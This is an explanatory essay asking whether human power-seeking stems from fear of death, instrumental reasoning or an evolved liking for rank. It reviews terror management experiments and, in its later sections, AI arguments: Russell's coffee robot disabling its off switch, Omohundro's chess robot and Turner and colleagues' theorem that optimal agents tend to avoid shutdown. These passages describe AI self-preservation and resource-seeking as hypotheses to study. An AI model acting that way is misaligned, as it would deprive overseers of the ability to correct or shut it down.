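# Does human power-seeking come from fear of death or from instrumental reasoning?

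## What the question asks and how the answers could be told apart

People compete for office, for the good opinion of others and for a name that will outlast them, often long after the effort has stopped making their lives easier. Psychologists, philosophers and biologists have offered three main explanations. According to terror management theory, people know that they will die, and status, achievement and a lasting name protect them from the anxiety this knowledge would otherwise cause. The argument from instrumental convergence is that power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that reasons well about means and ends will tend to seek it, whatever its goals and however it feels about dying. Evolutionary psychologists propose that social animals evolved a liking for high rank because ancestors who rose in their groups left more descendants.

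The question entered debates about artificial intelligence because a machine has neither a human fear of death nor an ape's ancestry, so the explanations lead to different predictions about whether it would seek power. In a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would still disable a person who might switch it off, if it could.

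### Power, status and legacy

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power over other people is control of what they get or do. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, a review of research on rank in organisations, define social power as asymmetric control over resources that somebody values. A manager who picks the staff for a prominent project therefore has power over only the employees who want to join it. That power shrinks if the employees can get the same opportunity elsewhere. Magee and Galinsky exclude actual influence from the definition because a person can hold power for years without using it.

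Status is rank in the eyes of others, and people gain it through prestige or dominance. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because of someone's skill, knowledge or generosity. Dominance is rank that someone holds by force, threat or the ability to make others worse off. Many psychologists use "status" for prestige alone. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, as distinct from the forced deference that powerful people receive, and excludes studies of dominance from its review.

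Researchers disagree about whether dominance earns people status. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) compared the ability to provide benefits with the ability to inflict costs. Each predicted higher status on its own, but when both were considered together, benefits explained most of the differences in status and costs added little or nothing. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, object that the questionnaire's wording for status already suggested prestige, and that some translations used the word "prestige" itself. They add that the two predictors overlapped too closely to separate their effects. In studies of real groups, by contrast, dominance and prestige were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.17 in three studies and a negative correlation in a fourth. The objection about measurement is fair, but reanalyses meant to correct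 the problem still gave dominance a smaller role than prestige. The disagreement is also partly about what "status" means, because people may obey someone without saying that they look up to him.

Legacy means the effects, works or reputation that outlast a person. *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries* (Markowitz et al., 2025) treats obituaries as a record of legacy that shows which contributions a society chooses to remember. In the interview *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations* (Vail, 2022), the psychologist described a questionnaire that separates wanting to be remembered from wanting to have a lasting good effect, remembered or not. People who scored high on wanting an effect did more for the environment whether or not others could see it. Those who scored high on wanting to be remembered did more when others could see it and less when nobody could. These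 are correlations, but they suggest that the two wishes lead to different conduct.

An ordinary medical career shows how all of these can occur separately. A junior doctor has a gift for diagnosis, and senior colleagues start to ask for her opinion. She has prestige, but no budget and no say over the rota. Ten years later she runs the department and decides who gets leave and which posts to fill, so she now has power. Suppose that she got the job through a relative on the hospital board. Her staff comply but don't respect her, like the subordinates of the supervisor in Anderson and colleagues' example, who got his job through nepotism. If she keeps order by threatening people with bad references, she also has dominance. When she retires, her power passes to her successor in a day, but a checklist she wrote in her second year stays in use for decades, on wards where nobody knows who wrote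 it.

Power and status tend to reinforce each other. Magee and Galinsky note that organisations often entrust resources to respected people, and that controlling resources can win respect. But a person can have one without the other, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, an experiment in which thoughts of death made people want fame would not show that they wanted control.

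### Final goals, instrumental goals and evolutionary reasons

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Promotion is an instrumental goal for a clerk who seeks it only for the salary. An observer could test this by offering the clerk the salary without the promotion and seeing whether the clerk still applies for the promotion. The same test works for power in principle. If someone already has everything that power could bring and still wants more power, either power has become a final goal for that person or it serves another goal that the observer has missed.

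That last possibility makes the answers hard to tell apart. Anderson and colleagues say that a motive is fundamental only if it does not derive from another one. A child's wish for ice cream doesn't count, since it is a form of hunger. They conclude that the desire for status is fundamental, but the rival explanation they tested most closely was the need to belong. They looked at whether status still predicted well-being and behaviour after accounting for how accepted and liked people felt. That leaves open whether status matters because it calms a fear of death. They also cite evidence that people's self-esteem depends on their status. But according to terror management theory, self-esteem holds off anxiety about death, so the theory's supporters would expect the same finding.

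The motive a person acts on is also distinct from the reason that motive exists. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) distinguishes proximate explanations, which describe how a behaviour works, from ultimate explanations, which describe why it exists. Both can be true of the same behaviour. A child who reaches for a ripe fig wants the sweetness, and the child has a taste for sweetness because ancestors who liked sugar got more energy from their food.

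Instrumental convergence and an evolved drive for power can therefore both be right. Rank was useful to people's ancestors as a means to food, mates and safety. Selection could have turned that usefulness into a liking for rank that people now feel directly, without calculating its benefits. Power would then be a final goal for people today, and the desire for it would have evolved because power was useful to their ancestors.

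Terror management theory and the evolved drive are harder to reconcile, because they make competing claims about what motivates people now. If a lawyer stays at the office until midnight to make partner, terror management theory attributes this to unease about death that the lawyer may not notice, while the evolutionary account attributes it to a plain liking for being above other people. Both accounts can accept an evolutionary origin for the fear, since terror management theorists regard anxiety about death as a by-product of two traits that selection favoured, the wish to stay alive and the intelligence to see ahead. Deciding between them requires evidence about motives, such as whether the liking for high rank grows when people think about death, and not just proof that high rank helped our ancestors to have children.

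### Two senses of mortality

"Mortality" can mean that death is certain or that a being can be killed. To see the difference, suppose that a person has the same risk *h* of dying every year. The chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the average time until death is 1/*h* years. A powerful person might use guards, clean water and good doctors to cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, which would raise the average from 50 years to 100. But for any *h* above zero, the chance of surviving *n* years approaches zero as *n* grows, so power can delay death but not prevent it.

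An agent that can be killed has a practical reason to seek safety, even if it does not fear death. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious instrumental goal that agents with different final goals would share, because an agent loses all power to pursue its goals when it dies. The same reason applies to storing food, making allies, acquiring weapons and saving money.

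The certainty of death gives people no instrumental reason to seek power, because no amount of power can prevent it. They can respond to it only symbolically. *Symbolic Immortality*, an essay on the wish to leave a mark that survives the body, gives the example of the poet John Keats, whose verses stand for him and still reach readers nearly two centuries after his death. A ruler who doubles the palace guard is responding to the danger of being killed. Commissioning an enormous tomb won't lengthen the ruler's life, but it may also impress the living, so even monuments are ambiguous evidence.

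Some beings are mortal in only one of these senses, or know of only one. A hen will run from a fox that could kill it, but nobody has shown that hens know that every hen dies. A computer program has no natural lifespan, but an operator can switch it off. Such cases help separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in adult humans, who can be killed and also know that they will die.

### What each answer predicts

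The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation, taken alone, were the main source of power-seeking.

| Case | Terror management theory | Instrumental convergence | Evolved drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death reminders | People strive more for whatever their culture values, and more than after other unpleasant reminders | Little change, unless the reminder alters beliefs about danger or time left | No special effect of death; a threat to rank should matter more |
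| Animals and small children | No striving of this kind before an individual understands death | Striving in proportion to the ability to plan and to what power would bring | Rank-seeking in social species and early in childhood |
| People who gain nothing further from power | Striving continues, since death is still certain | Striving stops | Striving continues, since the liking does not depend on a benefit |
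| Shorter lives | More striving as death comes closer, above all for a legacy | Less effort on power that pays off late, unless the goal reaches beyond the person's life | Striving follows age and rivals, not the number of years left |
| Artificial agents | None from death anxiety itself | Yes, in capable agents whose goals power would serve | None, unless training produced a similar drive |

Existing studies partly fill in the row on children. Zeng and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which children as young as two form stable orders of dominance. *Children's understanding of death* (1984), a review, concluded that most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is irreversible, ends the body's functions and comes to everyone. *Children's and adults' understanding of death*, based on interviews with 136 British children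 and adults, found that children understood key aspects from as early as four or five. Children therefore rank one another at least two years before most of them could fear death as an adult does, which counts against the idea that all rank-seeking comes from that fear. It is weaker evidence about adult ambition, because a two-year-old who shoves another child to get a toy may want only the toy, and an order of dominance can form in a playgroup where nobody wants rank as such.

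Evidence from animals that live alone is harder to interpret. In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that instrumental goals must be weak motives compared with built-in ones, because orangutans, which are not social, show no domination. But an animal that forages alone has little to gain from controlling others, so we would expect little domination even if power-seeking comes from instrumental reasoning. A more informative case would be an animal that plans well and would benefit from controlling others, but whose ancestors never lived in ranked groups.

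People who gain nothing further from power are hard to find outside a laboratory. A billionaire who buys a newspaper may want influence over a tax bill, and a retired minister who keeps giving speeches may need the fees. If people kept seeking power after it had clearly stopped benefiting them, that would count against usefulness as their motive, but it would not show whether they were driven by fear of death or a liking for rank. Reminding people of death is a better way to tell those two motives apart. The instrumental argument, unlike its rivals, is also conditional, because Tarsney asks what an agent would do if it chose well among means to its ends. Humans often do not choose well, so someone who passes up useful power may simply have reasoned badly.

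Terror management theory and the instrumental argument imply opposite effects of a shorter life, which makes this row useful for telling them apart. Power usually takes years to build and its benefits come later, so a person with two years left has less instrumental reason to start, unless the aim is something like their children's security or a firm's survival. Under terror management theory, if approaching death increases anxiety, the same person should strive harder. Comparisons are difficult because people near death also tend to be older, sicker and further along in their careers than those in the comparison group.

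Training complicates the evidence from artificial agents. A system trained on human writing has been exposed to many descriptions of ambition, whatever caused that ambition in people. If the system sought power, its behaviour alone would not show whether it had inferred that power was useful or was reproducing a human pattern.

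## The case that awareness of death drives the search for power

The idea that fear of death lies behind ambition is old, but its modern form comes from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The denial of death*, Becker (1973) argued that people have an urge to heroism, meaning a wish to stand out and to count for more than anyone else. He thought that small children show this urge openly. In his view, when a brother and sister quarrel over who got more juice, each is mainly checking that the other does not come first, because people get their sense of worth from symbols and so have to keep comparing themselves with those nearby.

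Adults find the wish to matter embarrassing, so they disguise it by watching a bank balance grow, buying a slightly better house than the neighbours' or working for a promotion. Becker called a society's roles and ranks a hero system, because they teach people what they must do to matter. A statesman can feel he matters by leading a country through a war, and a coal miner by bringing a family through hunger and disease. Both can believe that something they made or served will outlive them. Psychologists call this symbolic immortality, to distinguish it from literal survival in an afterlife.

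First Things' *Hero systems*, a short collection of passages from Becker, includes his claim that heroism is "first and foremost a reflex of the terror of death". But in his opening chapter he also traced heroism to a self-absorption that organisms acquired over ages of protecting themselves, and to the child's need for self-esteem. Neither requires any knowledge of death. His most vivid example is children quarrelling over juice. Such quarrels start before most children understand that they will die, so they fit an evolved liking for rank at least as well as they fit terror. Becker argued from psychoanalysis, philosophy and everyday observation, and did not test his claims himself.

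### From the wish to live to the wish for rank

The social psychologists Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski read Becker's books in the early 1980s and turned his argument into terror management theory. In *The Worm at the Core* (2015), they recall that well-known colleagues walked out when they presented it in 1984. They also recall a journal editor telling them that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence, which they have been collecting ever since.

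Solomon and colleagues start from the premise that humans want to live but can foresee that they will certainly die. Humans can therefore feel the terror an impala feels at the sight of a lion even when no lion is near. The researchers claim that this knowledge would cause panic, but that two beliefs normally prevent it.

One is faith in a cultural worldview, a shared account of where the world came from, what gives life meaning and how a good person behaves. Worldviews also offer literal or symbolic immortality. The other is self-esteem, the belief that one is living up to the worldview's standards. People need both, because someone who is sure that heaven exists but equally sure they haven't earned a place there will find little comfort in the belief.

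Solomon and colleagues trace the calming effect of self-esteem to early childhood. Small children depend on their parents for safety. They learn that good behaviour brings love and protection and that bad behaviour puts both at risk, so feeling good about themselves comes to feel safe. As they grow up, they come to rely on the approval of the wider culture instead of their parents' approval. Supporters of the theory can therefore explain why toddlers compete for rank before they know about death. They can say that toddlers do it to feel safe, and that the fear of death becomes a motive for the same habit later. But this explanation also weakens the theory, because a habit that formed without a fear of death might also persist without one.

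Terror management theory is a theory of why people want to be worth something, and it explains power-seeking only with the added premise that their culture respects the powerful. Cultures differ in what they admire. Among the Dinka of Sudan, people think most highly of the man with the largest herd of long-horned cattle. In the Trobriand Islands, a man's worth depends on the size of the pyramid of yams that he builds in front of his sister's house and leaves to rot. Where a culture admires wealth, office or command, fear of death should lead people to pursue them. In a monastic order that prized humility, the same fear should make monks humbler.

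### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test the theory by inducing mortality salience, the state of having one's own death in mind. Participants fill out a packet of personality questionnaires. Half of them also answer two questions in the packet, about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what will happen to their body as they die and afterwards. The others often write about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not deadly, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from a bad mood alone. After a few minutes of unrelated tasks, the researchers measure an outcome, such as how much the participants like somebody who has praised their country.

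The unrelated tasks distract people from the reminder of death. *Terror Management and Marketing* (Mandel and Heine, 1999) summarises earlier experiments in which the reminder worked only on people who had a chance to think about something else. Thoughts of death also came to mind more readily after the distraction than straight after the questions. The usual explanation is that people control thoughts of death while they are aware of them, but once their attention moves on, the thoughts still come to mind easily and people start to defend their beliefs and self-esteem.

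In the first such experiment, in 1987, Solomon and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Tucson, Arizona, to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had answered the questions about death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The theorists had expected thinking about death to make the judges uphold their culture's moral code more firmly. In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (1990), Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues asked 46 Christian students to judge two strangers, one Christian and one Jewish, from their questionnaires. Students who had written about death gave the Christian stranger a higher total over six ratings than the control group did (30.3 against 27.7) and the Jewish stranger a lower one (26.5 against 28.9). Psychologists call this pattern worldview defence.

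Solomon and colleagues count more than five hundred supporting studies, and report that reminders of failure, rejection or intense pain do not have the same effects as reminders of death. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce results of this kind, including Sætrevik and Sjåstad in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife et al. (2025) describe the size of the effect as still unclear.

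The fear itself is hard to find in these experiments. Greenberg and colleagues note that the death questions changed neither people's reported mood nor their physical arousal. Supporters reply that the defences work before any anxiety reaches awareness. They may be right, but then a typical study observes only the reminder of death and the changed judgement, and the researcher infers the fear that connects them.

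Experiments on self-esteem measure anxiety more directly. Solomon and colleagues gave some participants a flattering personality profile and others a neutral one. Half of each group then watched footage of an autopsy, an execution and war, while the other half watched nature scenes. The footage of death made people with neutral profiles more anxious, but those with flattering profiles reported no more anxiety than people who had watched nature scenes. In a second experiment, students who believed they had done exceptionally well on a word test sweated less than others while they waited for electric shocks. However, the students did not expect the shocks to do them lasting harm, so the result fits the idea that self-esteem calms people in general, even when they are not thinking about death.

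### Death and the wish for power

In *Power and Death*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2016) applied this approach to power. They reasoned that powerful people feel secure and worthy, so thoughts of death should make people want power. They expected the effect to be stronger in men. In several of their six experiments, participants wrote about either their physical death or dental pain. They then rated how far they agreed with ten statements, including one about wanting a powerful position in an organisation and another about wanting to be the dominant figure in a group (Zimmerman, 2016).

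Men who had written about death reported more interest in acquiring power than men in the comparison group, but the same was not true of women. The two sample statements concern control over people and a leading place among them, which makes this closer to a test of power-seeking than studies of jewellery or celebrity are. But participants only had to agree with statements, and someone who would like a powerful position might still turn one down after learning about the hours. The scale also cannot distinguish people who want to run things from people who want to be admired.

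Two further experiments followed people over the next week. Men who had thought about death later reported behaving more dominantly during that week, and again women did not. Both sexes reported more helpful and generous behaviour. Pfeffer told Zimmerman that thinking about mortality changes behaviour over time, but the evidence is the participants' own reports. A man who left the experiment wanting to see himself as forceful might have remembered the same behaviour as more dominant. The increase in generosity is what we would expect if people respond to death by trying to be good by their culture's standards, which should make them kinder as well as more ambitious. Fear of death would then cause helping at least as much as domination.

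Pfeffer attributes the difference between men and women to social norms that make ambition more acceptable in men. This fits the theory, in which culture determines what earns self-esteem. But the theory's supporters could also have explained an effect in both sexes by saying that everyone admires power, or an effect in women alone by saying that women have more to prove. Belmi and Pfeffer did at least predict the direction. A stricter test would measure beforehand how much each person values power, then check whether the reminder of death affects only those who value it.

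The remaining three experiments reversed the order and tested whether feeling powerful reduces anxiety about death. In one, participants played a game as either the chief executive or a subordinate in an organisation. Chief executives did tasks such as reading confidential salary documents, while subordinates did tasks such as typing memos. Everyone then watched a weather report and a medical autopsy, and rated how tense, upset, anxious, nervous or worried they felt after each. The autopsy raised anxiety in both groups, but more among the subordinates. Across these experiments, women gained as much relief from feeling powerful as men did.

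Comparing the two roles cannot show whether the executives felt calmer than usual or the subordinates felt worse, since typing someone else's memos for an afternoon may itself upset people. A weather report is also a very mild comparison for an autopsy. A film of a painful but harmless operation would have helped show whether power protects people from thoughts of death in particular or from anything gruesome.

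A larger problem is that even if power calms people, they may not seek it in order to be calm. A violinist may find that practising quiets her worries and still practise because she loves the music. In Belmi and Pfeffer's own results, power reduced anxiety in women, yet thinking about death did not make women report wanting more power. Perhaps, as Pfeffer believes, the women had the motive but norms held it back. The relief may also be a side effect of power in both sexes and play little part in why anyone pursues it.

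An experiment could help to decide between these readings by giving men another source of self-esteem. Researchers would remind men of death, praise half of them for something unrelated to power, such as a score on a word test, and then ask them all how much they want power. If the men wanted power to quiet a fear, the praise should remove the extra interest that the reminder produced. Solomon and colleagues report a similar effect for worldview defence: Americans whose self-esteem had been boosted did not turn against critics of America after a death reminder. The same result for power would be much stronger evidence that fear is the motive than a finding that powerful people feel calm.

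Pfeffer also told Zimmerman that people who feel powerful tend to believe they are less vulnerable to harm. This explanation differs from the one based on self-esteem because it involves the danger of being killed rather than the certainty of death. The essay question about physical death may raise both concerns, and psychologists also dispute whether people react to such reminders because of death itself or because of a loss of control.

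### Money and luxury goods

Money is a general form of power because its owner can exchange it for many different things. It can also display rank, which is the use Mandel and Heine studied. They gave 74 students a take-home questionnaire with 18 questions about either fear of death or depression. The students then completed a mood scale, which served as a distraction, and rated four advertisements on three seven-point questions about how effective the advertisement was and how much they wanted the product. Mandel and Heine asked them to imagine that they had graduated and earned a comfortable salary. The table shows the average ratings.

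| Product | After questions about death | After questions about depression |
|---|---|---|
| Rolex watch | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| Lexus car | 4.68 | 4.12 |
| Chevrolet Metro, a cheap car | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Pringles crisps | 4.08 | 4.36 |

The gap for the Rolex was about 0.48 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' conventions, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The gap for the Lexus was about 0.39 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce 10% of the time. The contrast between the two luxury products and the two ordinary ones was clearer (p = 0.01). Mood was nearly identical in the two groups, so the death questions did not have their effect by worsening people's mood.

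Two details fit the theory less well. Students with a higher score on the fear-of-death scale did not respond more strongly than the rest, although 74 people are too few to rule out such a difference. The table of results also shows slightly fewer hours given to the Red Cross after the death questions (8.2 against 8.7). If thoughts of death make people strive for whatever their culture admires, one would expect them to increase charity as well as the appeal of the Rolex.

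*Of Wealth and Death* (Kasser and Sheldon, 2000) found that people who had written about death expected to be worth more in fifteen years, and to spend more on pleasures such as clothing and entertainment, than people who had written about a neutral topic. In a second study, participants managed a forest in a game, and those who had written about death were greedier and used up more of it. The forecasts in the first study may reflect optimism as much as desire. The game comes closer to measuring behaviour, but writing about a neutral topic controls for unpleasantness less well than writing about dental pain would, and an anxious person might also take more than their share to prepare for hard times.

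The response also depends on the person and on the kind of reflection. Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues (2004), in *Greed, death, and values*, found that a standard reminder of death increased greed only among people who already cared a great deal about things such as wealth and image. A deeper reflection on their own death, modelled on reports from people who had nearly died, made such people less selfish. Kasser describes later studies in which several days of thinking about what one's death would mean could reduce materialism. Terror management theorists can reply that the defences they describe operate on thoughts outside awareness, so prolonged reflection works differently. Even then, it would be wrong to say that knowledge of death makes people in general grasping, since at most a passing thought of death does this to people who already value wealth highly.

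Becker thought that money attracted people as a symbol of power, which let them feel large, lasting and in control instead of small and helpless. In *Money as an existential anxiety buffer*, Gasiorowska, Zaleskiewicz and Kesebir (2018) tested whether seeing money keeps thoughts of death away. In their first experiment, 69 Polish students spent thirty seconds memorising either a 50-złoty banknote or an abstract picture. They then filled in missing letters in 26 words, nine of which could be completed in a way related to death. For example, one fragment could become *tratwa* (raft) or *trumna* (coffin). This task is a common measure of how readily death comes to mind, known as death-thought accessibility. Students who had seen the banknote produced an average of 1.4 death-related words, compared with 2.2 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

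The students in that experiment had not been reminded of death, so the result might mean only that money gave them something else to think about. In later experiments, Gasiorowska and colleagues combined banknotes with death reminders in Polish and American samples, and money prevented the usual rise in death-related words. One experiment also measured participants' self-worth, sense of control and belief in their own effectiveness, and only self-worth accounted for the effect. If that holds up, money soothes people by making them feel valuable, which has more to do with status than with what money can do. But Gasiorowska and colleagues also cite earlier work in which saving money eased fear of death much better than spending it. Savings can't impress people who don't see them, but they do keep the owner's options open, so this finding fits better with the idea that power is what comforts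 people. It is therefore uncertain which aspect of money matters.

### Fame and the appeal of powerful leaders

Fame is one of the more direct routes to symbolic immortality, since a famous name can last for centuries. *Toward understanding the fame game* (Greenberg, Kosloff and colleagues, 2010) reported three experiments in which people reminded of death wanted fame more, were more interested in having a star named after themselves, and liked an abstract painting more when they believed a celebrity had made it. The star result is the most telling because neither status nor practical usefulness explains the star's appeal very well. Few people would ever learn its name, and it would give its owner no influence over anyone. *Symbolic Immortality* reports that the advertisement promised ownership of the star for billions of years, and that people who had thought about death were also willing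 to pay more for it. However, this suggests a wish for a legacy rather than for control.

Becker's later work connects death and power in another way, through the people who obey. *Death Anxiety and the Political Economy of Power*, an essay on his book *Escape from Evil*, describes his account of early societies, in which skilled hunters, warriors and shamans gained wives, food and hunting grounds. Becker asked why everyone else accepted this. He answered that the hunters, warriors and shamans seemed able to defy death, and that others followed them in the hope of sharing the protection.

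The founders of terror management theory asked participants to choose among three imaginary candidates for governor after reading a statement from each. One candidate promised careful planning, another promised shared responsibility, and the third told voters that they belonged to a special state and a special nation. In the control condition, 4 of the 95 participants chose the third candidate, but almost eight times as many did so after a death reminder. Fear of death might therefore help ambitious people win power by making voters more willing to support them, even if it had no part in making them ambitious.

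## The case that any agent with goals has reason to seek power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that even people with modest wants would keep seeking power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a person's power as their present means of getting some future good. He saw in all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He allowed that some people hope for greater pleasures than they have, but he thought that others, who would be content with moderate power, seek more because they cannot otherwise secure what they have.

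Suppose two farmers share a valley with no police. Each would be happy with the land they already have, and neither is unusually nervous. One hires two guards to protect his barn. His neighbour can't tell whether they will defend his barn or raid hers, so she hires three, which gives him a reason to hire more.

In Hobbes's sentence, death is only the point at which the striving stops. He did think that people fear death, specifically violent death at the hands of others, but he listed this fear among the passions that incline people to peace. It gives them a reason to accept a common ruler and hand over some of their power. In terror management theory, fear of death instead makes people strive more.

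Hobbes's argument depends on rivals, because the farmer would need no guards if he lived alone in the valley. The modern argument is more general, because it would apply even to an agent with no rivals.

### From chess to coffee

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot plays no more games once somebody switches it off, so any plan that allows this scores badly against its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this argument and explained it to friends.

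The robot would also benefit from resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. The robot would also have a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until somebody persuades it to burn them, and then works against everything it used to value.

This argument assumes that the agent pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro expects it to because inconsistency wastes resources. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such preferences, and a machine that could modify itself might remove them in advance. But the pressure to become consistent may be weak. Bostrom (2012) points out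 in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

Bostrom, a philosopher, also gave the argument its general form. He held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can infer little about what an agent ultimately wants from how intelligent it is. Its instrumental goals are easier to predict, and Bostrom listed five that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Neither he nor Omohundro used the word "power" much, but Tarsney observes that most or all of these goals are ways of having it.

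Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and Bostrom objected that the word suggests an urge like hunger. Filing a tax return is useful to people with very different aims, because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with those aims, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Stuart Russell uses a coffee-fetching robot to make the same point about survival. Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver one cup, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is then at most 90%. If it can disable the switch without putting the delivery at risk in some other way, doing so is the better plan. The same holds for any nonzero chance of being switched off. But if disabling the switch had a 15% chance of spilling the coffee, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

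A robot like this would behave differently from one that was afraid of dying. It would have no reason to resist being shut down if a second robot was certain to bring the coffee instead, and its reason to keep running would normally end once it had delivered the cup. Bostrom notes that a program able to make exact copies of itself need not care much about any one of them, whereas humans usually value their own survival for its own sake. However, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* argues that a copy would still usually protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anybody else's. Bostrom adds that even an agent asked to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if checking had no downside for it.

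He also describes cases in which seeking resources is not worthwhile. An agent without the technology to exploit extra material may do better to use what it has, and an agent that arrives late may find that its competitors already own everything within reach.

### A definition of power

Examples such as these can't show that *most* goals give an agent reason to seek power, because whoever picks the examples can pick goals that suit the argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to count goals instead.

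They used the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that takes actions to move between states and collects reward. The model specifies which states exist, which actions the agent can take in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 is worth 5 if it comes one step later and 2.5 if two steps later.

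A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total of discounted reward. The optimal value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected total for an agent that starts in *s* and follows an optimal policy.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so a person who is tied up has little of it. To measure the power of a state, they keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function *R*. For each *R* they take the optimal value of the state, and then they average:

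Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per future step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states in which the agent has more power. Even an unambitious action can therefore be power-seeking compared with an alternative. For example, staying alive and keeping a few options open is more power-seeking than dying.

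### One final state against three

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a final state where it must stay forever. If it goes right, it reaches a second fork, where it can choose among three other final states. The reward for each state is drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent is also patient, meaning its discount factor γ is so close to 1 that only the reward in the final state matters.

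Such an agent should head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three are to the right, so going right is optimal three times in four. This is true for any reward distribution in which ties have zero probability.

If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, we can also calculate the power of each position. The left-hand state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets a single draw there, which averages 1/2. The second fork, on the right, has a power of 3/4, because the agent gets the best of three draws. The chance that all three fall below a number *x* is *x*³, which makes the average of the highest 3/4.

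The advantage shrinks if the agent is impatient, because the final states on the right are one step further away. Let *b* be the reward at the second fork and *m* the best of the three rewards beyond it. Going right is better when the left-hand reward is below (1 − γ)*b* + γ*m*. With uniform rewards, the chance of this is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 72.5% for an agent with γ = 0.9 and 62.5% for one with γ = 0.5. An agent that cares only about the next state has no reason to favour either side.

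Even a perfectly patient agent should go left one time in four, because when what it wants is on the left, the extra choices on the right are useless to it.

### What "most reward functions" means

The three-in-four figure depends on drawing every reward from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would also hold for goals that favour particular states, so they looked at what happens when you swap rewards between states.

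If four final states have rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the states. In 6 of them the 9 is on the left, and in the other 18 it is somewhere on the right. Any four different numbers would give the same split. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Their claim that most reward functions favour going right means that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

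The proof pairs each reward function that makes left the best choice for the patient agent with one that makes right the best choice. It does this by swapping the reward of the left-hand state with that of one particular final state on the right. Different starting functions produce different results after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

The swap works only if the right-hand side contains a copy of the left, meaning that the labels of states can be exchanged so that every long-run outcome on the left becomes one on the right. A long-run outcome can be a final state or a cycle, such as a robot patrolling for ever and splitting its time equally between two rooms. The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such agents, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, most reward functions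 make it optimal to end up in the larger set, provided that the agent's remaining options involve none of the same states.

For less patient agents, the copy must also match the paths and their timing, which is a much harder condition. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry.

The theorem applies to being switched off, because that is a single state the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. They considered every possible reward function instead of the game's usual score. Most of these make it optimal for a patient player to avoid an immediate death, because thousands of long-run outcomes remain open to a living player. The result does not depend on any reward function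 placing a special value on survival.

The theorem does not make power-seeking optimal by definition. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a position from which an agent can reach any of three final states. Going north-east leads more directly to a position from which it can reach only two of them. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the northern position has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But going north-east is optimal two times in three, because going north is a detour whenever the best final state is one of those two.

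Turner and colleagues also warn that "most" counts every rearrangement equally, although designers are more likely to choose some goals than others. Their definition measures power over an environment, and they say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks such power would take power away from others.

### Resources, imperfect agents and training

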